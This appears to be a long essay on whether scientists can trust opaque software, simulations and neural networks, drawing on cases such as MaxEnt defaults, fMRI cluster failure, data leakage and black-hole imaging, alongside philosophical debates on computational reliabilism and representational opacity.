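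Joppa later wondered whether other scientists reasoned the same way. He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research surveyed people who build species distribution models, which use the climate and other conditions where a plant or animal has been found to predict where it can live. *Science* published their results on trust in 2013. Nearly 30 per cent of respondents said they used a program because it had been validated against other methods in peer-reviewed publications. Among those who preferred programs with menus and buttons, the figure was 57 per cent. Eighteen per cent cited a close colleague's recommendation, and 7 per cent said the developer was well respected. Only 8 per cent said a main reason was that they had compared the program with other methods themselves.

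Joppa found this troubling, partly because journals rarely review the code itself. However, a published comparison with other methods tests what a program produces, so it is a better reason to use the program than a friend's advice. The comparison's value depends on whether it covered the same version of the program and a similar problem.

Ahmed and colleagues, who included Joppa, reported the full survey two years later. It ran online for a month in 2011, and 364 people completed it. The team asked more than 130 people in the field to take part and pass it on, and also posted links on blogs and user forums. People who follow such forums may well care more about software than most, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the almost 35,000 other authors the team counted in the field.

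In that survey, 281 of 358 respondents said they consulted the original papers on their methods. They were more diligent than the phrase "black box" suggests, but a paper may not describe the current program, because developers change the code and seldom publish the changes. Respondents also knew that their models had weaknesses. About three-quarters agreed these models could make valuable predictions, but only 48 of 361 thought modellers adequately accounted for uncertainty.

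In *Species distribution modellers who don't code, want to code!*, Etherington (2017) looked at the data again and found that most respondents preferred software they controlled by writing code, and that many gave transparency as a reason. Writing code leaves a record of what the user did. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that many packages for R, the most popular language in the survey, have default values that people apply with little thought. A user can therefore write a script without knowing much more about the method than someone who clicks a button.

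Boettiger (2013), in *comforting trends in scientific software use*, objected that Joppa's team had not shown that any of the programs were faulty or that popularity was a bad guide to quality. The criticism is fair, because the survey showed why people trusted their software, but finding out whether this trust did any harm requires examining the results.

### Mistakes inside the program

Some harm comes from errors that users cannot see. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises a test of scientific software in which results that should have matched agreed to six significant figures at the start of a calculation but to only one by the end. The testers considered other explanations and concluded that software faults caused the disagreement. A scientist who saw only the final numbers from one program would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

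A programming error also led to the retraction of several papers on protein structures in the early 2000s. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations*, by Jirasak Wong-ekkabut and Mikko Karttunen, describes how the program gave the structures the wrong handedness, like drawing a left glove as a right one. The papers passed peer review at leading journals, and Wong-ekkabut and Karttunen think they probably influenced funding decisions about researchers whose results disagreed.

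Reading the code might have revealed this error, but checking the output could have too, since biologists know which handedness proteins have. Most users are more likely to manage that kind of check than to find a small mistake in a long program.

### What happened when people kept the default settings

Other harm comes from programs that work as their developers intended. MaxEnt, one of the most popular programs for species distribution models, takes little effort to run because it can set its options automatically. Two of these options matter a great deal. The "feature classes" determine which shapes of curve the program can use to relate a species to, say, rainfall. The "regularisation multiplier" sets a penalty for complicated models. If the penalty is too small, the model may fit noise in the data, and if it is too large, the model may miss real patterns.

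By 2012, several papers had warned that MaxEnt's default settings could work badly when a species had been seen in only a few places. Morales, Fernández and Baca-González (2017), in *MaxEnt's parameter configuration and small samples*, checked whether researchers had acted on these warnings. They found 244 articles from 2013 to 2015 that used MaxEnt with at most 90 sightings, and recorded what each reported about the two settings.

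| Setting | Researchers chose it | Default | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature classes | 39 articles (16%) | 97 (40%) | 108 (44%) |
| Regularisation multiplier | 19 articles (8%) | 106 (43%) | 119 (49%) |

Only nine articles reported choosing both. Some researchers who did not report their settings may have chosen them carefully, so the true number could be higher. But readers of those articles cannot tell, and the share of articles that omitted the settings grew over the three years.

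Morales and colleagues then took 20 articles that had used the defaults and modelled the same sightings with 72 other combinations of settings. They picked the best combination with a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The resulting maps usually resembled the default ones in broad outline but often differed in how much land they showed as suitable. For one species with seven recorded sightings, the default model marked about 144,000 square kilometres as suitable and the best-scoring model about 447,000. In four of the 20 cases, the area where the two models' predictions matched was smaller than the area where they differed.

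This does not show that 20 published maps were wrong. Morales and colleagues used the same climate data for every species, so they did not repeat the original studies exactly, and the model with the best score may still be wrong about where a species lives. The defaults also did not consistently make the area too large or too small. But a conservation agency that used one of these maps to decide which land to protect might have decided differently if somebody had changed two settings. Researchers could have avoided this without reading MaxEnt's code if they had known that its defaults were unreliable for small samples, which was already in the literature.

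### False positives in brain scans

Even experts in brain imaging did not know how badly a common method could fail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are active. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels. Software first keeps every voxel whose signal passes a threshold, then tests whether any remaining cluster is too large to be a coincidence. Researchers normally accept a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one false cluster anywhere in the brain.

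Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this with scans of 396 healthy people who had lain in the scanner without a task. They analysed randomly drawn groups as if the people had been doing a task, using the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Any activity detected was a false positive, because there was no task to cause it. About 50 in 1,000 such analyses should have shown any activity. With a threshold of 0.01, as many as 600 did for some combinations of settings. A stricter threshold of 0.001 gave far fewer, though often still more than 50.

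The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to 3 million analyses and traced most of the problem to the bell-shaped curve that the packages used to describe how similarity between voxels falls off with distance. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the packages calculate. The error is worse at low thresholds, which let through larger clusters.

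The assumption was a known part of the statistical theory, although press reports blamed a bug. A user who understood the code perfectly would have found the bell-shaped curve, but could not have known from the code that scans of real brains do not follow it. Researchers had seldom tested the methods on real data because scans are expensive. Eklund's team could do so because other scientists had begun to share their scans.

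The packages' defaults seem to have affected how many researchers were exposed to the problem. FSL's default threshold was 0.01 and SPM's was 0.001. Nichols's *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) gives the thresholds used in 480 earlier studies. Of the 68 that used FSL, 65 per cent used 0.01. Of the 298 that used SPM, 69 per cent used 0.001 and only 7 per cent used 0.01. Some laboratories may have had their own reasons for choosing these thresholds.

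Nichols wrote the post mainly to correct an exaggeration. The 2016 paper had implied that the problem affected all 40,000 or so published fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the figure. He now estimated the number that had used the worst thresholds:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for testing many voxels at once, the share of those that looked at clusters, and the share of those that used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. The journal first declined to publish a correction but later agreed. Nichols also estimated that in another 13,000 papers, researchers had not corrected for multiple tests at all, a statistical mistake that no software package required them to make.

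Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers used the worst setting. After critics called the pretended tasks unrealistic, they repeated the analysis with more realistic ones and got essentially the same result. They do not say that 2,500 papers are wrong. A strong effect would probably survive a better analysis, but one that only just passed the test deserves great scepticism. Few researchers had archived their data, so in most cases nobody can check whether the result holds.

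Even in this careful test, Eklund's team kept the program's default for the voxel size to which it converts the scans. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary on *Cluster failure* that the results also depend heavily on this setting.

### A pump that needed no power

Physics can sometimes reveal a bad simulation setting when statistics cannot. One research group simulated water in a carbon nanotube, a hollow cylinder of carbon about 2.3 nanometres long, with three fixed electric charges beside it. The water flowed steadily in one direction, and the group proposed using the effect to build molecular pumps. But the simulated pump had no energy source. Wong-ekkabut and Karttunen point out that such a tube could propel itself through water forever, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

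They traced the flow to three settings. The most important concerned "charge groups", which save time by treating several atoms as one unit when the program selects which electric forces to calculate. The simulation had applied them incorrectly near the three charges. The other two settings, the routine that held the temperature steady and the infrequent updates of each atom's list of neighbours, could also produce a false flow. Another team independently confirmed the diagnosis.

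Wong-ekkabut and Karttunen warn that it is very easy to reproduce the false flow with default settings. They later found a similar flow in simulations of a protein channel in a cell membrane, although the same settings would have caused no trouble in a membrane without the protein. A user who had tested the settings on the membrane alone could therefore still have been misled when simulating the channel. Updating the neighbour lists at every step, which should make a simulation more accurate, sometimes increased the false flow, because the error from updating them less often had been cancelling another error.

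Their rule that the user is always to blame seems too harsh when a program's defaults cause the error, but in this case the user could have noticed that the result was impossible. Schappals and colleagues agree that user error matters a great deal and add that experienced users make such mistakes too.

### When the test itself is wrong

In machine learning, users often make a mistake called data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Suppose a model has learned nothing general and only guesses between two answers, but remembers every case it has seen. On new cases, it would be right 50 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the test cases also appear in the training data, its score will be

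0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%,

and the researcher may conclude that it has found a weak but real pattern. Leakage is often harder to see than this. For example, two scans of the same patient may end up on different sides of the division, or somebody may use the whole data set to decide which measurements to include.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage errors in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. They also re-examined studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

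A model's opacity does not cause leakage. A simple formula with two easily understood parameters would also get an inflated score if the researcher tested it on the data used to fit it. Someone who understood every weight in a neural network would still have to check where the test cases came from.

### Can scientists divide the work of checking?

No scientist can check every tool, and science would be much slower if they tried. Philosophers disagree about what justifies trust in unchecked tools, but some ways of organising the checking are still better than others. Joppa recommends that journals review code and that universities teach scientists to write it. Boettiger thinks neither will achieve much unless universities also reward people for good software. He would rather trust a program with a long history and many active users than one that a reviewer had read once. He welcomes the fact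 that scientists increasingly share the same programs, since many people can find and correct errors in a shared program, while a private one may have only one reader.

The fMRI case supports him. A few people tested the packages on behalf of thousands of users. By 2018, users of all three packages could run a permutation test, which does not need the faulty assumption. The test shuffles the data many times to estimate how large a cluster chance alone can produce. A researcher can benefit from the test without understanding why the old method failed.

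The same case shows the risks of shared software. An error in a popular package affects everyone who uses it, and if everyone assumes that somebody else has tested the program, perhaps nobody has. Even when someone does test it, the results may not reach users, as happened with the warnings about MaxEnt. Boettiger advises developers to "fix the software, not the people". Since so many researchers keep the defaults, changing a bad one can probably prevent more errors than publishing another article telling users to be careful. A program could also warn users when they have too few sightings, or print its settings with every result so that they end up in the paper.

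But no default suits every problem, as the protein channel showed. Users therefore still need to know what kinds of problems people have tested the program on, and to compare its output with something they know independently. They can leave most of the program's inner workings to specialists, as long as some specialists do examine them and users hear about what they find.

AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, can choose the settings and run the simulation themselves. If an agent accepts the defaults, there may be no person who knows which ones it used. But an agent could also run all 72 combinations of MaxEnt settings and report how much the map changes. Which happens will depend largely on what people ask the agent to do and whether they require it to keep a record.

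## Can scientists trust results they cannot trace?

Biologists had relied on microscopes for about two centuries when the physicist Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how diffraction, the spreading of light around small objects, helps to form the image. Doboszewski and Elder cite a discussion of microscopes in a 1983 book by the philosopher Ian Hacking to show that people can come to trust a method without knowing how it works. They can check a microscope by looking at something whose shape they already know, or by comparing its image with one from a microscope that works on different physical principles.

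A microscope's user can trust it without following the light through its lenses, and simulations may deserve trust for similar reasons. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, traces the microscope's reliability to the laws of optics that its makers used, the user's prior knowledge, and a scientific community able to accept or reject the user's reports.

Alvarado also regards simulations as instruments, closer to a microscope or telescope than to a whole experiment, but draws a stricter lesson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stresses that a new instrument goes through a long period of refinement and calibration, during which nobody is sure how well it works. A simulation can be harder to calibrate than a microscope, because scientists often use simulations where they have few observations to check them against.

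### Justification by a reliable process

In 1979, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know why the process is reliable. Goldman later compared this to making coffee. A good espresso from a bad machine is luck, so it gives you no reason to expect another. If a reliable machine makes you a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, even if you don't know how the machine works.

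Durán and Formanek applied this idea to simulations and called it computational reliabilism. On their view, a researcher is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from the simulation and the simulation is reliable. The researcher does not have to go through the 500 billion pair calculations in a long argon run. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma, of University Medical Center Utrecht, extended the view to medical AI. Grünke, in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, similarly concludes that opacity is not in principle an obstacle to learning from simulations.

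It is difficult to find out which simulations are reliable. Durán calls a simulation reliable if it tends to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a record of correct answers is not quite enough. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert knowledge.

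Failures matter because competent programmers learn from them. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm. Someone could have recognised all these warning signs without tracing the software's calculations.

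Durán and Formanek illustrate agreement between models with two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail, while the other divided the population into geographical cells and assumed that people within a cell mixed evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of the population infected was larger in the second, by 5 to 10 per cent. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. It is some reason, because it makes the peak date less likely to depend on how either model represents contacts. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement can't show that those conditions were right.

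The four kinds of evidence also differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they have no way to measure the difference. They add that climate scientists have to rely more on experts because scarce data make validation difficult. This is awkward for the theory because the stronger kinds of evidence may be lacking where scientists depend on simulations most.

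### A high score is not enough

In his later work, Durán sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and low error rates. The second is scientific practice, which covers how well the program's concepts and assumptions fit established knowledge. The third is social, and includes debate, replication, and whether a wider community accepts or rejects the results.

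His main example shows why he wants more than accuracy. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs.

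Durán denies that this result justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang used no theory of either. The network had good indicators of the first type but none of the second.

Durán is surely right to reject the network, but doing so fits poorly with his own definition, which counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. If the network could sort strangers' faces correctly, it would meet that definition without any theory of crime. A better objection, which Durán raises in a footnote, is that nobody has good grounds to expect the same accuracy on other photographs. To settle this doubt, one could test the network on many new faces or find out which features of the photographs it was using. The first method doesn't require looking inside the network, which is consistent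 with reliabilism, but the second does.

Other scholars have also questioned whether reliability can replace transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma name this as one of the most prominent worries among commentators on their 2021 article.

### Should scientists trust simulations by default?

Some philosophers think scientists may rely on simulations without collecting this kind of evidence first. They draw on Tyler Burge, who argues that people are entitled to trust their senses and other people's testimony unless they have a reason not to. If a stranger tells you the time, you don't ask for proof that their watch works. Burge thinks people could know very little without this default trust. He also applied the idea to mathematical proofs that rely on computers.

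Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended it to simulations in 2014. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a chain of justification runs from the experts who built the simulation, the methods they used and the underlying mathematics to the result. In 2017, Beisbart argued that because simulations are so complex and opaque, it is reasonable to treat them like the senses or testimony and assume that they work.

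Symons and Alvarado replied in 2019 that trust in simulations is not so easily justified. When a computer helps with a proof, Burge can say that the result has the same kind of justification as the rest of mathematics. But a simulation also depends on approximations, hardware and fitted parameters, which need empirical evidence. In the argon model, for instance, confidence in Newton's second law is no reason to believe that ε should be 120 kelvin. Even in pure mathematics, we don't trust a person's calculations just because we trust the rules of arithmetic, since we also want to know whether that person is good at applying them.

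Symons and Alvarado also point out that testimony and the senses are familiar, whereas a complex simulation is often a new assembly of parts. Even if each part has worked before, perhaps nobody has tested them together. They therefore think scientists need separate grounds for trusting a simulation.

Symons and Alvarado make a similar reply to philosophers who trust the modellers' skill. People who consult an oracle also trust whoever interprets it. A theory of scientific trust ought to explain why scientists are in a better position than the oracle's followers. Symons and Alvarado doubt that an appeal to skill can explain this without evidence that the skill produces true results.

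Default trust still seems sensible for a student who simulates liquid argon in a popular package under ordinary conditions, mostly because other people have already tested the package on similar problems. The student is relying on their evidence. The chemists who ran AMPAC on sulphur compounds also trusted their program, and had no sign that it was using another method's parameters. Trusting a program until doubts arise gives little protection against errors that users have no reason to suspect.

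### Who checks the checks?

Computational reliabilism requires more evidence than this, but that evidence needs support too. Durán and Formanek give the example of a racial segregation simulation that places people at random. If its random number generator is faulty, the results are not trustworthy. The modeller therefore needs a reliable way to test the generator, and perhaps a reason to trust that test.

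Goldman's original theory stops this regress because it counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek object that this cannot explain why scientists bother with verification. They therefore let users rely on a reliable simulation without further proof, but require a researcher who says that a verification procedure is reliable to give reasons. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

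Every theory of knowledge has trouble saying where reasons end, so the same trouble with simulations is less damaging than it sounds. In practice, some chains of reasons end in something people can check without the simulation. For example, a physicist can derive on paper the exact value for the average kinetic energy of the atoms in an argon program. Other chains end less well. A climate modeller who asks whether a cloud parameter is right may arrive at an expert's judgment, which the expert may have formed by working with similar models.

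The requirement to give reasons also makes computational reliabilism more like its rivals. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is unclear whether this chain of reliable sources differs from the chain of entitlements that Symons and Alvarado criticise. The requirement does seem to distinguish them, but it also means that somebody has to understand at least the checks, if not the simulation.

### What a sample of tests can show

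Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, describes the view as an attempt to get round opacity and reassure people that they can trust computational methods. For this to work, someone must be able to estimate how often a program goes wrong. Symons and Horner point out that software errors do not occur at random, which suggests that such an estimate may be impossible.

Testing every path through a program is seldom practical. A program with only 27 independent yes-or-no choices has 134,217,728 paths, and testing them at one per second would take over four years. With 40 choices, it would take almost 35,000 years. Faster computers help little, because ten more choices multiply the number of paths by 1,024, so a machine that tests a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

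Testers can check only a sample of runs. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs all give the correct answer, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000. This holds even if the faults cluster on a few paths, as long as the runs are drawn at random from the same mix of problems that users will have. That condition is hard to meet, because programmers tend to test the cases they think of and users keep finding new ones. Thousands of tests at room temperature will miss a fault that affects only very low temperatures, but a chemist who studies supercooled water will encounter it in every run.

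The encyclopedia entry's conclusion that reliabilists may not even be able to use a program's success rate as evidence seems too strong. A reliabilist can answer that only the paths that matter for a given use need to be correct, and can limit the claim of reliability to the tested range. Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors.

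A defender can also point out that many paths are practically the same. The argon program's cut-off creates an enormous number of paths, but the same few lines of code handle every pair of atoms, and a few well-chosen tests can cover pairs on both sides of the cut-off. This is a good reply for the argon program, but only because somebody has read the code and knows that the paths are alike. A defender cannot give the same reply for a program whose code nobody has read.

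### How does the tool fail?

Suppose two thermometers are each right 95 per cent of the time, but one is occasionally wrong for no apparent reason and the other is always wrong below freezing. The second would be unsuitable for the Arctic. Alvarado argued in 2025 that assessing a technical device's reliability requires knowing the nature and source of its errors, and that opacity matters most when people are trying to find out how something fails.

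The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, illustrates the danger. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software converted a measure of the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the value exceeded this limit, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Nobody could have predicted the failure from the software's record alone, but a person who knew about the limit could have.

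In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected to reliabilism by appealing to rare but serious errors. He argued that a single very bad mistake can be enough to withdraw the judgment that an algorithm is reliable, even though it barely changes how often the algorithm is right. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this to be a real challenge and proposes several ways to meet it.

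He first separates random errors from systematic ones. If researchers run the algorithm again under similar conditions and the same serious error returns, it is very unlikely to have been bad luck. If it does not return, they may keep their trust in the algorithm. For systematic errors, the response depends on what went wrong with the evidence of reliability:

- If conditions have changed, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. A face-recognition program that worked before the pandemic may fail when people wear masks.
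- If people relied on the wrong evidence, they should replace it when better evidence becomes available.
- If nobody thought to look for the relevant evidence, a wider debate may reveal the gap. One American program flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

These rules are sensible, and they answer the charge that a reliabilist must either ignore a serious error or abandon the algorithm. But they mostly apply after someone has noticed an error. They would not have saved Ariane 5, and nobody could relaunch the same rocket to check whether the error recurred. In Durán's view, the engineers relied on the wrong evidence and could have used evidence about how the software handled larger numbers instead. However, they would have had to know how the software stored numbers to recognize that they needed this evidence. Durán says that his conditions probably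 do not cover every case.

Researchers can often discover when a tool fails by testing its outputs, as Eklund's team did with real brain scans, so the objection does not show that users must understand everything inside a program. Predicting failures under new conditions from such tests is much harder, because it usually requires some idea of why the tool works.

### Trusting a black box in astronomy

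Doboszewski and Elder agree with reliabilists that scientists can trust opaque methods, but they also specify when. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that works like a single dish the size of the Earth. In 2019, its team published the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87. In 2022, the team published an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Analysis is slow, and the 2024 image of M87's black hole used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the analysis if astronomers can rely on it.

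An easier case comes from the Hubble Space Telescope. Asteroids sometimes leave trails across its pictures, and 11,482 volunteers searched part of the archive and marked 1,488 trails. Astronomers trained a neural network on these examples and ran it on the full archive, where it picked out 2,487 possible new trails. The astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder argue that nobody needs to know how the network made its choices, because people checked the examples it learned from, its performance after training, and its final results.

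Astronomers rejected about a third of the network's finds in the last check, so the whole procedure, including their work, deserves trust here, rather than the network alone. Their check caught only false alarms, so estimating how many trails the network had missed would require searching some of the pictures again.

Doboszewski and Elder propose three conditions for using an opaque method where scientists already have results to compare it with. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Scientists should also keep track of any bias their choices introduce, and test the method on cases they have already studied by other means. Doboszewski and Elder illustrate the first condition with a network that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. When trained on galaxies from one set of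 simulations, the network failed on galaxies from another.

If astronomers want to see something new, such as finer detail around a black hole, they have no earlier results to test the method against, so Doboszewski and Elder add a fourth condition, that the results should agree with those of independent methods. To see why the methods must be independent, suppose two methods each produce a false ring in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will show a false ring in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. If both errors always have the same cause, the second method adds nothing and the figure is still 10 per cent.

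The Event Horizon team already works this way without machine learning. Its telescopes fill only a small part of the imaginary Earth-sized dish, so many different images fit the data. The algorithms select among them using assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. The team therefore used several algorithms with many settings. For Sagittarius A*, the images fell into four groups, three of which showed a ring, and the evidence strongly favoured the ring. The bright spots on the ring changed position depending on the method, so the team did not trust them.

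### Why the plasma simulations are more troubling

To interpret the images physically, the team compared them with simulations of hot plasma swirling around a black hole. Doboszewski and Elder think that, in the case of Sagittarius A*, these simulations are more worrying than a neural network, even though they follow explicit equations from known physics.

The team tested its simulations against eleven observed facts about Sagittarius A*, including its size, its brightness and how much that brightness varies. None of the standard models matched all eleven. Two models matched, in every set of simulations, the nine facts that did not concern variability. The team also tried models with less common assumptions. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

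The team could not tell why the models failed, and this, rather than the failure itself, makes the models opaque. Some physics might be missing, one of the eleven facts might be wrong or wrongly applied, or the computer might have calculated something inaccurately. Astronomers also use these simulations to infer the black hole's properties, and then use what they know of the black hole to test the simulations. This is Duhem's problem again, and it is the kind of opacity that worries Alvarado, since the scientists know that their tool fails but not how.

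The asteroid network is opaque too, but an astronomer can check its result by looking at the picture for a trail. Looking at Sagittarius A* doesn't reveal which assumption about the plasma is wrong. Comparing simulation programs can rule out some numerical mistakes, but it can't expose a wrong physical assumption that they all share. The same kind of simulation is less troubling for M87's black hole, where a clear class of models does match the observations.

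The problem can also affect machine learning methods trained on simulations. One such method, PRIMO, used 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes to learn which fine details tend to accompany which larger features. Its makers used it to produce an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO does not use a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder consider it less opaque than methods that do. But the extra sharpness comes from the simulations, so they do not think astronomers should rely on details finer than the telescopes can resolve.

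PRIMO has passed some useful tests, including reconstructing simulated black holes after training on patterns of random noise instead of plasma simulations, although it then needed more components. But it is hard to treat PRIMO as an independent check on the 2019 image, because its makers set the size of their simulated black holes partly from the mass that the team had estimated from the same observations. For Sagittarius A*, where no simulation matches all the evidence, a method trained on simulations could also reproduce their mistakes. A second method trained on the same simulations might then agree with the first because it reproduced the same mistakes.

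## Is machine learning opaque in a new way?

PRIMO learned its patterns from simulated black holes, but physicists wrote the equations behind those simulations. They chose to describe the plasma by its density, velocity and magnetic field, and each of these has its own variable in the program. Similarly, σ in the argon model is still roughly the diameter of an atom, even if its fitted value makes up for errors elsewhere.

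The weights of a neural network have no such roles. Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise tumours in scans. The researchers choose the scans, the labels ("tumour" or "no tumour"), the number of layers and the training algorithm, but the training process determines which features of a scan the network treats as signs of a tumour.

Grünke illustrates the difference by comparing two chess programs as they were in 2019. Stockfish judged positions by rules that its programmers had written, including a value for each piece. AlphaZero used a network that had learned to judge positions by playing against itself, so its programmers did not have to set those values.

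### What do the numbers inside a network stand for?

Humphreys came to think that networks are opaque in a way his original definition did not make clear. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) called this representational opacity in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. A model is representationally opaque if people cannot tell what its internal numbers represent.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains the idea by contrasting networks with ordinary scientific models. The representations in ordinary models are mostly local, meaning that each part stands for one thing, as σ does. A network's representations are usually distributed, so many units (the points where the network adds up its weighted inputs) together represent one feature, and each unit helps to represent many features. The network's representations are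 also implicit, because someone has to transform the numbers to find out what they refer to.

For example, suppose two units in the network output p + q and p − q, where p is the roundness of a spot on a scan and q is its brightness. If the outputs are 5 and 1, then p is 3 and q is 2. Neither unit alone stands for roundness, but anyone who knows the two formulas can recover it. A real network may have thousands of units, and nobody knows the formulas. Its features may also not match any human concept. Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some such features are "permanently unknowable".

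Scientists have always tolerated some ignorance of how their models work inside. Greif accepts this in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, but adds that they were never supposed to be ignorant of what a model represents. He also points out that a computer's basic operations resemble nothing in particular, since the same additions can serve a model of argon or of an epidemic. People have to supply the meaning at a higher level. In a simulation they do much of this beforehand, when they write the equations and name the variables, whereas in the tumour network they do it only for the input scans and output labels.

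### Do scientists lose control?

Humphreys feared that computers could become a new scientific authority whose findings people cannot translate into their own terms. Ratti restates this as a fear of losing epistemic control, and he thinks such control depends on two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a method responds to the standards of the field that uses it. Tracing means that at least one scientist can follow how the method works in terms of those standards. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists can check each step against accepted benchmarks and explain how the final result came about.

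The tumour network could fail on both counts. Suppose the scanner in the cancer ward prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Most scans with the mark show tumours, so the network may learn to respond to the mark. It will do well on other scans from the same hospital, but for a reason no doctor would accept. In psychiatry, as Ratti describes, researchers have usually selected features of brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, by hand, and colleagues could question the choice. When a network constructs its own features, this modelling decision is much harder to trace.

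Ratti nevertheless rejects Humphreys's conclusion as too pessimistic, partly because he thinks how much opacity matters depends on what scientists want. Biologists who want to explain how genes and proteins produce a cancer cannot read the mechanism off a large network. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. He also stresses that people still make many decisions, such as what makes a set of patients representative and whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. He concludes that scientists keep partial control, though the tools also influence them. Networks are better at classifying than at revealing mechanisms, so biologists who rely on them may come to focus more on questions of classification.

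The argument about goals is convincing wherever independent measurements exist, as they did for the asteroid trails. The argument about human decisions is weaker, because in the hospital example people chose the patients, the labels and the measure of success, and the network still learned the mark. Such choices limit what a network can learn, but we cannot tell from them which of the remaining patterns it has learned.

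### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how the training algorithm changes a network in response to data from not knowing what the network has learned from the data. A programmer might fully understand the algorithm and have no idea that the network relies on the mark in the corner of each scan. A radiologist who knows nothing about algorithms could discover this by covering that corner and watching the accuracy fall.

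Physicists ran a similar test in 2018. Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then removed the information about the particle's mass from the data. In one version, the network could then only guess, so it must have been using the mass. The physicists could run this test because they already suspected that mass mattered. If a network detected something unexpected, they might not know what to remove.

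Boge thinks opacity about what a model has learned has no counterpart in simulations. People wrote the algorithm that determines how a simulation turns out, even if they cannot follow all its steps.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard draws a different distinction, between opacity in training and opacity in inference. A network is opaque in training if experts cannot say how the data led to its weights. It is opaque in inference (when people use the finished network) if they cannot say why an input leads to its output. In the hospital example, a question about inference would be why the network classifies this patient's scan as a tumour. A question about training would be which earlier scans shifted the weights towards that classification.

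A very small network can have one kind of opacity without the other. The model y = abx, which illustrated non-identifiable parameters, is in effect a network with two weights in a row. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 6. With a suitable step size, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights by the rules

new a = a + 0.1 × b × (6 − ab)

new b = b + 0.1 × a × (6 − ab).

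If both weights start at 1, both end at about 2.45. If a starts at 1 and b at 2, they end at about 2.2 and 2.7. Anyone can see why either finished network turns 1 into 6, so neither is opaque in inference. But a person who has only the final weights cannot tell what values training started from.

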